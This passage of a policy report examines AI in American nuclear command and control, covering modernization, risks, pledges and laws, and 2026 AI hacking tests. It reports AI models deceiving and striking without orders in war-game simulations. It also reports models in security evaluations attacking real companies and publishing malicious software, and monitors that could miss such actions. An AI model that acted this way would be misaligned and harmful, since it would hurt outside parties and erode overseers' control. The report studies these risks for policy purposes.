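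### Old equipment and its replacements

Much of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) dates from the Cold War. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970, and buried cables from the 1960s still connect its launch centers to its silos. Until 2019, one of the networks that coordinate the nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Space Force is building new infrared satellites to detect missile launches, the Air Force is converting newer Boeing 747s into flying command posts, and the Navy has ordered new aircraft to relay orders to submarines.

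Admiral Richard Correll, who runs U.S. Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon was rebuilding its missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time as its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, while also integrating AI and autonomous systems. He called this a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) cites a projected cost of nearly $1 trillion over the next decade to operate, sustain and modernize the arsenal.

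Replacing Minuteman with the Sentinel missile will affect launch control more than any other part of the modernization, because the Air Force is also replacing the launch centers and cables. One plan is to spend $2 billion on hardened underground links, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026).

The Sentinel program is late. In 2024, after its estimated cost rose to about $141 billion, the Pentagon withdrew its "Milestone B", the formal approval for full development. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that the Air Force expected a new decision by the end of 2026. By September, the Air Force had stacked an inert missile upright to prepare for a first flight test in 2027, according to *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight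 testing* (Stassis, 2026). But Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that month that the new cost figures were not ready. Minuteman crews will therefore depend on their current unlock codes and launch votes into the 2030s.

The Pentagon also wants to connect nuclear command to its other networks through Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its plan to link sensors and commanders across the armed services. One of the five lines of effort in the plan's 2022 strategy is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). AI is central to the stage that the strategy calls "make sense", in which software sorts incoming information for commanders. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop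 a framework to guide its spending on the plan and measure progress, which suggests it did not yet have an adequate one.

### AI in use, planned and proposed

In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Five months later, participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that AI was already part of some NC3 components. The disagreement may be mostly about how to define NC3. Intelligence staff use machine learning to process satellite images, and planners use those images to choose targets. Shanahan might call this an adjacent system, while others would count it as part of NC3.

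*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Scharre is director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon had used AI for intelligence and planning in the fighting with Iran. Work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) was continuing.

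American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. In a paper for the roundtable, Austin Long of MIT, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff, assessed the possible uses of AI in each function by comparing their risk with that of present practice.

| Function | AI or automation in use | Proposed for AI | Long's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management: training, maintenance, logistics | None that he names | Predicting failures, updating cryptographic keys and software | Modest or negligible |
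| Planning: war plans and targets | Machine learning for satellite images | Bomber routes, new attack options in a crisis | Fairly low |
| Situation monitoring: warning and intelligence | Highly automated processing of radar and infrared data | Combining sensor data with past launches and intelligence | Modest |
| Decision-making: assessment and advice | None that he names | An interactive handbook, then recommendations to the president | Rises with each step |
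| Force direction: sending and carrying out orders | None that he names | Restoring broken communications, reassigning missiles to targets | Low for communications, high for reassignment |

The officers in charge have stated their intentions but said little about particular systems. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll said in August 2026 that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions and coordinate autonomous systems with human control.

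No senior American official has publicly proposed giving AI the launch decision, and Long noted that both China and the United States have rejected the idea. He thought it might appeal to a leader who feared being killed and trusted neither his generals nor a successor, as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimeter.

Modernization could still weaken the existing safeguards in at least five other ways. The evidence for them ranges from published strategy to an expert's suggestion.

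### More connections and shared software

Many launch networks rely on isolation from the internet. Joint All-Domain Command and Control would reduce that isolation because its purpose is to move data between systems that used to be separate. The strategy is good evidence that the Pentagon intends to do this with NC3, but it doesn't show that anyone has connected a launch circuit to a wider network.

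How much a new connection matters depends on what it can carry. Suppose a launch center reports on its missiles to a commander's display through hardware that lets data flow only outward. An intruder who took over the display could show the commander false reports but could not reach the missiles through it. If the connection also carried software updates back to the launch center, the center would no longer be isolated.

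Common software is a risk even when systems are not connected, because a hidden fault in a program would be present everywhere it runs. Shanahan wrote that the Air Force alone has over 100 NC3 systems, and that many conventional sensors and networks also feed, or could feed, into nuclear command. He warned that a small error in one AI model could spread through linked systems and have much larger effects elsewhere. No current simulation can capture how the whole nuclear command system would behave in a real crisis, so testers might not find such an error beforehand.

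The old patchwork at least forces an attacker to learn many unrelated systems. The Air Force plans underground links for Sentinel, which suggests that it will keep dedicated lines for its missiles, but they would not stop a fault that arrives in the software.

### Fewer manual steps and less isolated hardware

Some safeguards work because a person has to do something by hand. Couriers carry launch codes to bases and submarines, crews open safes, and staff phone the sensor sites. These steps are slow and prone to human error, so they are obvious candidates for automation.

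Long suggested that AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could make sure that cryptographic keys and software across the nuclear force are up to date. This is the use he thought carried modest or negligible risk compared with the status quo. His rating is reasonable if the worry is that an AI will make mistakes, because people also miss updates.

Long's comparison with today's error rates sets a standard that looks far too low if the AI might be misaligned, or if an intruder might take control of it. Keys determine which messages a system accepts as genuine, and a software update can change what the system does. An agent that managed both would have the kind of unsupervised power that the two-person rule is meant to deny to any individual. Long was writing about routine updates and did not propose that AI should handle launch codes, but someone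 worried about a hostile insider would need a different comparison.

He also thought AI might prevent errors like the one at Minot in 2007. It probably could have caught that one, since a program that compared the movement plan with the weapons database would have detected the swapped pylon. But the crew at Barksdale found the warheads by looking at them. If crews stopped looking because the software had already checked, the software would replace their check instead of adding a second one.

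Long's idea is only a suggestion, and the public sources cited here do not show that anyone has adopted it for nuclear forces.

### Reliance on AI assessments

Long saw a benefit in AI that combined satellite and radar data with records of earlier launches and intelligence on an enemy's readiness or submarine patrols. He thought the added risk of a false alarm over today's semi-automated system was probably modest.

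He may well be right about ordinary errors. Missile tests and space launches happen often, so engineers have plenty of data on what a launch looks like. But officers who received only a combined estimate could no longer check the satellite data against the radar data.

Adding intelligence reports also changes how a program should interpret a sensor reading. Suppose a program puts the chance of an attack at one in a million on an ordinary day, then receives a signal that is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. It should raise its estimate to about one in 1,000. If slanted intelligence reports had already raised the estimate to one in 1,000, the same signal would raise it to about one in two. An AI that wrote the intelligence reports could therefore make a false alarm look convincing without tampering with the sensors.

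Machine learning already affects nuclear targeting. Satellites produce more images than people can examine, so analysts depend on software to decide which ones to look at. Long wrote that this reliance had not produced risky results. It might even prevent mistakes such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

Shanahan worried more about warning and intelligence, since people tend to trust machines too much, especially when rushed and under stress. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, in assessments that support nuclear options. A year later, in a speech published as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said the most consequential risks may come from AI changing the information around commanders and "shaping what commanders believe to be true".

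### Less time to decide

Several participants in the roundtable defended slowness, and one argued that a delayed response can itself calm a crisis by giving diplomats and other human channels time to work. By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats AI adoption across the military as a race and aims to speed it up. Senior officers also want AI to speed up command decisions in Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

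Faster software could also give a president more time. It wouldn't change a missile's flight time, so if staff could assess an alarm in one minute instead of three, the president would have two more minutes to think. This is a good argument for processing warning data faster, but it doesn't apply to a crisis that develops over days, when no missile is in flight and speed mainly makes each side expect the other to act sooner.

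Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), doubted that human control would mean much if events moved so fast that people needed AI to keep up. Long saw a related problem in planning, where software might produce new attack options faster than leaders could consider them.

AI could even move the decision to a point before any launch. The military uses "left of launch" to mean stopping an enemy's missiles while they are still on the ground, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. In June 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reported that AI was increasingly part of the systems that predict launches, based on government documents, contract records and commanders' statements. If a prediction were wrong, satellites and radar could not correct it, because there would be no missile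 in flight to detect. A state that expected such attacks would also have a reason to fire early. Shanahan made the same point about AI that could track missile submarines and mobile launchers.

### AI agents on defense networks

An AI agent with its own account on a network would not have gone through the screening required of people who work with nuclear weapons. Code it wrote might end up in equipment that it had no permission to access.

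No source cited here documents an AI agent with an account on a nuclear command network. In 2025, Shanahan thought military and intelligence services were highly likely to adopt agents eventually, and he expected that enforcing prohibitions on an advanced agent would be much harder than directing it toward a task. Williams wrote in September 2026 that governments were embedding agents in core functions.

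An AI agent could affect nuclear forces even if no one had decided to use AI in them. For example, a contractor might use an agent to maintain the software in its test equipment, and technicians might later connect that equipment to a missile. In that case, the safeguard is the person who reviews the agent's code. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of changes a week will probably read some of them carelessly, and the agent would have many chances to get a bad one through.

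The people around the agents could become less reliable too. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out in another paper for the roundtable that some people have changed their behavior after long contact with AI systems. He thought the military's screening program would have to expand to account for this.

### How AI models played nuclear-armed leaders

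If officials ask an AI what to do in a crisis, its advice may lean toward escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received descriptions of them without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or unauthorized act.

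Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of the games without a time limit and in every game with one. This result is relevant to the worry about speed because a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning also faces a deadline. Payne cautioned that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the story.

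There are other reasons to be cautious about the percentages. Payne ran only 21 games, the games had winners, and one of the fictional states had a leadership described as tolerant of risk. No human players faced the same scenarios, though Payne cited a 2024 comparison in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested.

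An AI that escalates while playing a leader in a game is not necessarily misaligned, since it may be escalating to play the part well. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that is more relevant to misalignment. In its simulations with 12 models, models sometimes deceived without being instructed to and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

### The case for using AI

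Keeping the old equipment is also risky, as the outage at Warren showed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that most recent writing on the subject is negative and covers only a small part of what analysts should discuss. The claim that most of it is negative is a rough impression based on a search with an AI chatbot, but the sources here also cover dangers more than benefits.

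Cybersecurity is probably the strongest use of AI in nuclear command. An AI could look for flaws in old code before attackers find them and continuously watch a network for unusual activity. The Federation of American Scientists listed both among the uses the government should try first, along with maintenance and logistics. It also said agencies should require new tests and new approval before a support tool takes on a more sensitive job.

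According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), AI could also improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. It might have helped with some past false alarms. In October 1979, a program with a good catalog of objects in orbit might have identified the old rocket body that a radar had reported as a missile. In June 1980, software that compared the screens at different command posts could have detected within seconds that they showed different attacks.

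These examples work best if AI is an extra check and officers can still see the original readings. A program that could flag a warning as doubtful but never issue one would be unlikely to start a war by mistake. A misaligned one could still make officers doubt a real attack, which would weaken the "always" side of the always/never problem.

Long suggests that AI could find new routes for launch orders after an attack. This could also give leaders less reason to launch on warning or to give commanders launch authority in advance, because they would trust their communications to survive. Opponents of AI in nuclear command mostly object to uses closer to the launch decision. At CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, for example, Scharre argued against a motion that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems.

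Even an AI used for cybersecurity needs insider access that an outside attacker would want, because it has to read the traffic on the network it protects to find intruders. A misaligned AI that can only report to people could hide an intruder or waste the staff's time with false reports. One that can also block messages, change settings or install patches could cut off a valid order or open a way in for attackers, and the people watching might mistake either for routine protection.

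## Laws, pledges and reviews meant to keep launch decisions human

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea.

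No treaty backs any of these statements. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

### Who has promised what

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in August 2022, in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which covers the information a leader receives as well as the order. The Biden administration's nuclear review repeated the pledge two months later.

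In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association counts this as a reaffirmation of the earlier pledge, and the administration probably meant it as one. But the new wording omits the phrase "all actions", so read literally, it requires only one person somewhere in the process.

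Other states have made weaker or vaguer promises. Russia told the 2026 review conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. It also opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define the phrase. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for weapons to stay under human control. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle.

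The best-known statement is the November 2024 understanding in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was a real change for China. Earlier that year, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding blueprint with wording close to that of the 2022 paper. China did not endorse it, and the White House had disclosed that Beijing refused to make such a commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. But the understanding is only a sentence in a meeting summary. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, stresses that it covers the decision to use weapons and leaves out AI in the rest of the command system.

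The United Nations General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI, but these are recommendations and create no obligations. Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, drew written comments from Russia and Pakistan, among others. In 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution, on the risks of AI in nuclear command.

Diplomacy mostly stalled in 2026. At a military AI summit in Spain in February, 35 states signed a declaration, but the United States and China refused, according to the RealClearWire opinion article *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in May without an agreed document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The statements that the United States, Russia and France made to the conference about human control therefore remain in each government's own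 report.

The main advance came in September, when Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which refers to AI in general, not nuclear weapons specifically. The American account announced a dialogue on what it called super intelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification. Lonergan thought both made more sense as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, than as arms control.

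### What American law requires

The United States has gone further than a political statement, though not very far. In the U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the yearly defense authorization act, lawmakers declared it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". They named three things to protect:

- the functioning of weapon systems
- the validation of messages from command authorities
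- the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President"

The second item matters most against a forged order, because an AI that helped decide which messages were genuine would be part of that safeguard. But the section is a statement of policy, with no penalty, reporting requirement or definition of a positive human action. It also supports using AI in strategic communications, early warning and planning, provided the Pentagon takes care.

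Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the provision, described it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the first American policy on AI in nuclear command. The 2022 nuclear review had already stated the principle, but Congress was now putting a version of it into law, so a later president cannot drop it simply by publishing a new review.

The act for fiscal 2026 dealt with the Pentagon's AI more generally. LawAI, a legal research group, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. One creates a steering committee on advanced AI, and another requires a standard way of assessing the models the department uses.

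The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would ban the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The ban would be stronger than section 1638, but it would cover a use that no senior American official has publicly proposed. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill stresses human responsibility while urging the military to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

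### An officer with three minutes

Suppose a satellite reports missiles. An AI combines the report with radar data and recent intelligence, and drafts a one-page assessment that wrongly concludes an attack is probably under way. An officer has three minutes to approve it. The screen shows the AI's conclusion but not the sensor readings. The officer approves, the president orders retaliation, and the crews authenticate the order and turn their keys.

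| Text | What must stay human | Status | Does this launch comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Political pledge | Unclear, because the officer took part but may not have been in control |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Yes |
| Section 1638 | Positive actions in carrying out the president's decision | Policy stated in law | Yes |
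| American report, 2026 | A human in the loop for informing and executing | National report | Probably |
| Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | The launch decision | Not law by mid-October 2026 | Yes |

A mistaken launch would comply with nearly every text, and only the oldest one offers much ground for objecting.

The Pentagon's own definition would not help either. Since 2012 it has treated a human as in the loop if a weapon needs a person to select and authorize specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system does not need that person's approval. The officer in the example is formally in the loop, since the assessment cannot go forward without approval. But an officer who cannot check the assessment and approves everything has no more influence than someone on the loop, and perhaps less.

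An officer's approval is a meaningful check only if the officer can see the satellite and radar data separately from the AI's summary and has the time and authority to reject that summary. Strategic Air Command staff had separate access to the data in June 1980, but none of the pledges requires such access.

Governments do not agree on which systems the pledges cover. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight. The American definition of NC3 includes warning, planning and decision-making, while in China the term refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems. If both countries promised to keep humans in control of NC3, they might be committing to quite different things.

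The same problem arises in planning, well before a crisis. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quoted the head of U.S. Strategic Command as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large streams of data. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, worried that speed would erode human oversight of both war plans and the launch decision. If an AI drafted the options, the president would still make the decision, but the AI would have determined which options were available.

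### Fail-safe reviews

After a government makes a pledge, someone still has to check whether its equipment and procedures match it. One way is a fail-safe review, which Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use.

The American model for such reviews was the committee that Jeane Kirkpatrick led in the early 1990s. It is also the best evidence that they can lead to change, because a few years later the Navy began requiring codes from outside the submarine to launch its missiles, after resisting this for decades. But a review cannot force changes, and the Air Force took 16 years after the Fletcher Committee's report to move the Minuteman code.

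Congress ordered a new review in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022. The public sources cited here don't include any of its findings. As with the 1992 report, outsiders may have to judge it mostly by what the military changes afterwards.

In September 2026 Williams argued that every nuclear-armed state should carry out such reviews and include AI in them. She wrote that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI puts all three assumptions in doubt. Expertise is also a problem, because the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

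Her case is strong, and it gets stronger if the AI might be misaligned. Engineers can usually expect a faulty component to fail in tests as well as in service, but a misaligned AI might behave well whenever it detected a test. Reviewers would have to treat it as a possible hostile insider and ask what it could do with its access, however good its record. They would also have to review the intelligence and planning software that feeds nuclear command.

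### Whether anyone could check

Section 1638 does not require the following checks, but a government can use them to verify its own compliance fairly well. Inspectors can read system designs and trace which software produced each line on an officer's screen. They can also test the approval step by planting false AI assessments in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. If officers approved nearly all of them, human approval would be a formality, and the inspectors could report that result to Congress.

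Checking another country's compliance is much harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that governments recognize that restrictions on AI are difficult to verify, and that they manage the risk partly through limits they impose on themselves. A foreign inspector might confirm that a launch center has two keys and a safe, but not which software influenced the warning that led the crew to open the safe. Software can change the day after an inspection, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival study its launch network.

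Governments have found it easiest to promise not to let a machine launch their nuclear weapons, and that promise needs the least verification. A country would suffer the consequences of an error, so it has its own reasons to keep the promise even without knowing whether its rivals do. (A leader who fears a decapitating strike might see it differently, as some Soviet planners did.) Verification matters more for limits on AI in warning, targeting or planning. Su and colleagues expect the prospect of an advantage to keep states integrating AI more deeply, so each government would want proof that the other was holding back.

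Measures short of inspection might still help. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that the US and China exchange methods for testing models and finding their flaws before release. Perry World House sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies' testing practices are already partly public and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programs.

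### What supporters and critics make of the rules

Few people in this debate oppose keeping launch decisions human, but they disagree about how much it accomplishes. The Arms Control Association wrote in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) that a human in the loop is necessary but "woefully insufficient". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) had already discussed going beyond this requirement three weeks after Biden and Xi met.

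Supporters of further agreements answer that a modest start is worth building on. CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, urged Trump to reaffirm human control and move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level (CNAS 2026). Perry World House thinks critics overstate the objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, because militaries take years to adopt new technology and an agreement would govern the technology they use. That is plausible for launch systems, since the Sentinel missile program is moving slowly. It is less convincing for the intelligence and planning software used to advise commanders, which the Pentagon wants to adopt quickly.

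The most specific proposals came from American scholar Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding on nuclear use or attacking those systems by itself, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

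They fill a gap in existing pledges, which cover a state's own weapons but not what its AI might do to another state's. They also stop well short of a ban on AI in nuclear command. An expert view published by Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the dialogue that brought the two scholars together, calls such a ban unrealistic. Jiang's definition would be hard to extend to Russia, which rejects the phrase.

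A misaligned AI would not be a party to any of these agreements. Sisson's rule could still reduce the danger by limiting how many AI systems have standing permission and tools to attack nuclear networks. If one attacked anyway, a government could use the hotline to tell its rival that the AI had acted without orders. This might prevent a mistaken retaliation, but only if the rival answered the call and believed the message. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military line between the two countries is much use, because Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

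## What AI systems did to computer networks and ciphers in 2026

A rule against AI attacks on nuclear command systems matters only if AI could carry out such an attack. In 2026, government testers and AI companies published detailed accounts of models breaking into other networks, and researchers used models to find weaknesses in ciphers. No public source cited here describes an AI breaking into a nuclear command system.

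### The UK's hardest test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. One early range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. AISI also reported that by May a newer version of that model had completed the range in six of ten attempts, and had solved "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment, in three of ten.

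These ranges were easy targets because each had a weakness planted for the models to find and nobody defending it. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with help from a security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered parts, protected internal traffic and software that looks for attacks. AISI did not plant a way in.

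AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the cyber range Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took a median of 15.4 hours. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

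AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, but not how to do it. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

The test conditions favored the attacker in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, took these from the technical report:

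- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The lack of defenders probably matters most, because a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run. But AISI thought that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

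Zero Energy also makes the jump between models look sharper than it was. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17 to 39 percent, and neither model solved any "Elite" ones. Zero Energy's difficulty probably happened to fall between the two models' abilities.

In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks by criminals, but none of the attacks exploited new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

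### Claude models that attacked real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. It began the search and stopped all such tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

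In all four incidents, Claude models were doing exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computer. The models were told that this was a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the internet connected. They were not told which systems were off limits. As in AISI's tests, the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

| Model | What it did | How it ended or came to light |
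|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | The model recognized that the company was real and carried on; Anthropic found the runs later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, then reached a security company's database | The repository removed the software within about an hour; the session timed out while the model was preparing more |
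| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | The model realized the target was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the run about seven months later |

Two of the three companies in the first group had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

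In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because it had told the models that nothing around them was real. In September it revised this view and blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly classified evidence that way only three times, or about 1 percent of the time.

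Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model remarked on this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it kept acting outside the test in about 45 percent of replays with or without those signs. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet kept it from publishing by its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

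Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on AI to classify the results. It has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records for a separate investigation. Anthropic's account is still fairly credible, because the company withdrew its own milder explanation and published the worst transcript.

These cases show that an AI can attack real systems while reasoning that it is only taking part in an exercise. Mythos 5 explained away evidence that the systems were real, whereas officers during NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 trusted the data that contradicted their screens. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with others or hid what they had done, so the cases do not show an AI scheming against its makers.

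Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behavior. But a separate monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. In a simulated replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

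AISI had a similar incident in tests that began on 25 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and OpenAI wrote that the instructions named systems that were out of bounds. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer.

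### Lattice ciphers and an unpublished discovery

Governments are replacing many of today's ciphers because a large enough quantum computer could break them. Several replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These ciphers are secure only if certain problems are hard to solve, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in the grid. Designers often use lattices with extra structure to make the keys smaller, but the structure may also help an attacker.

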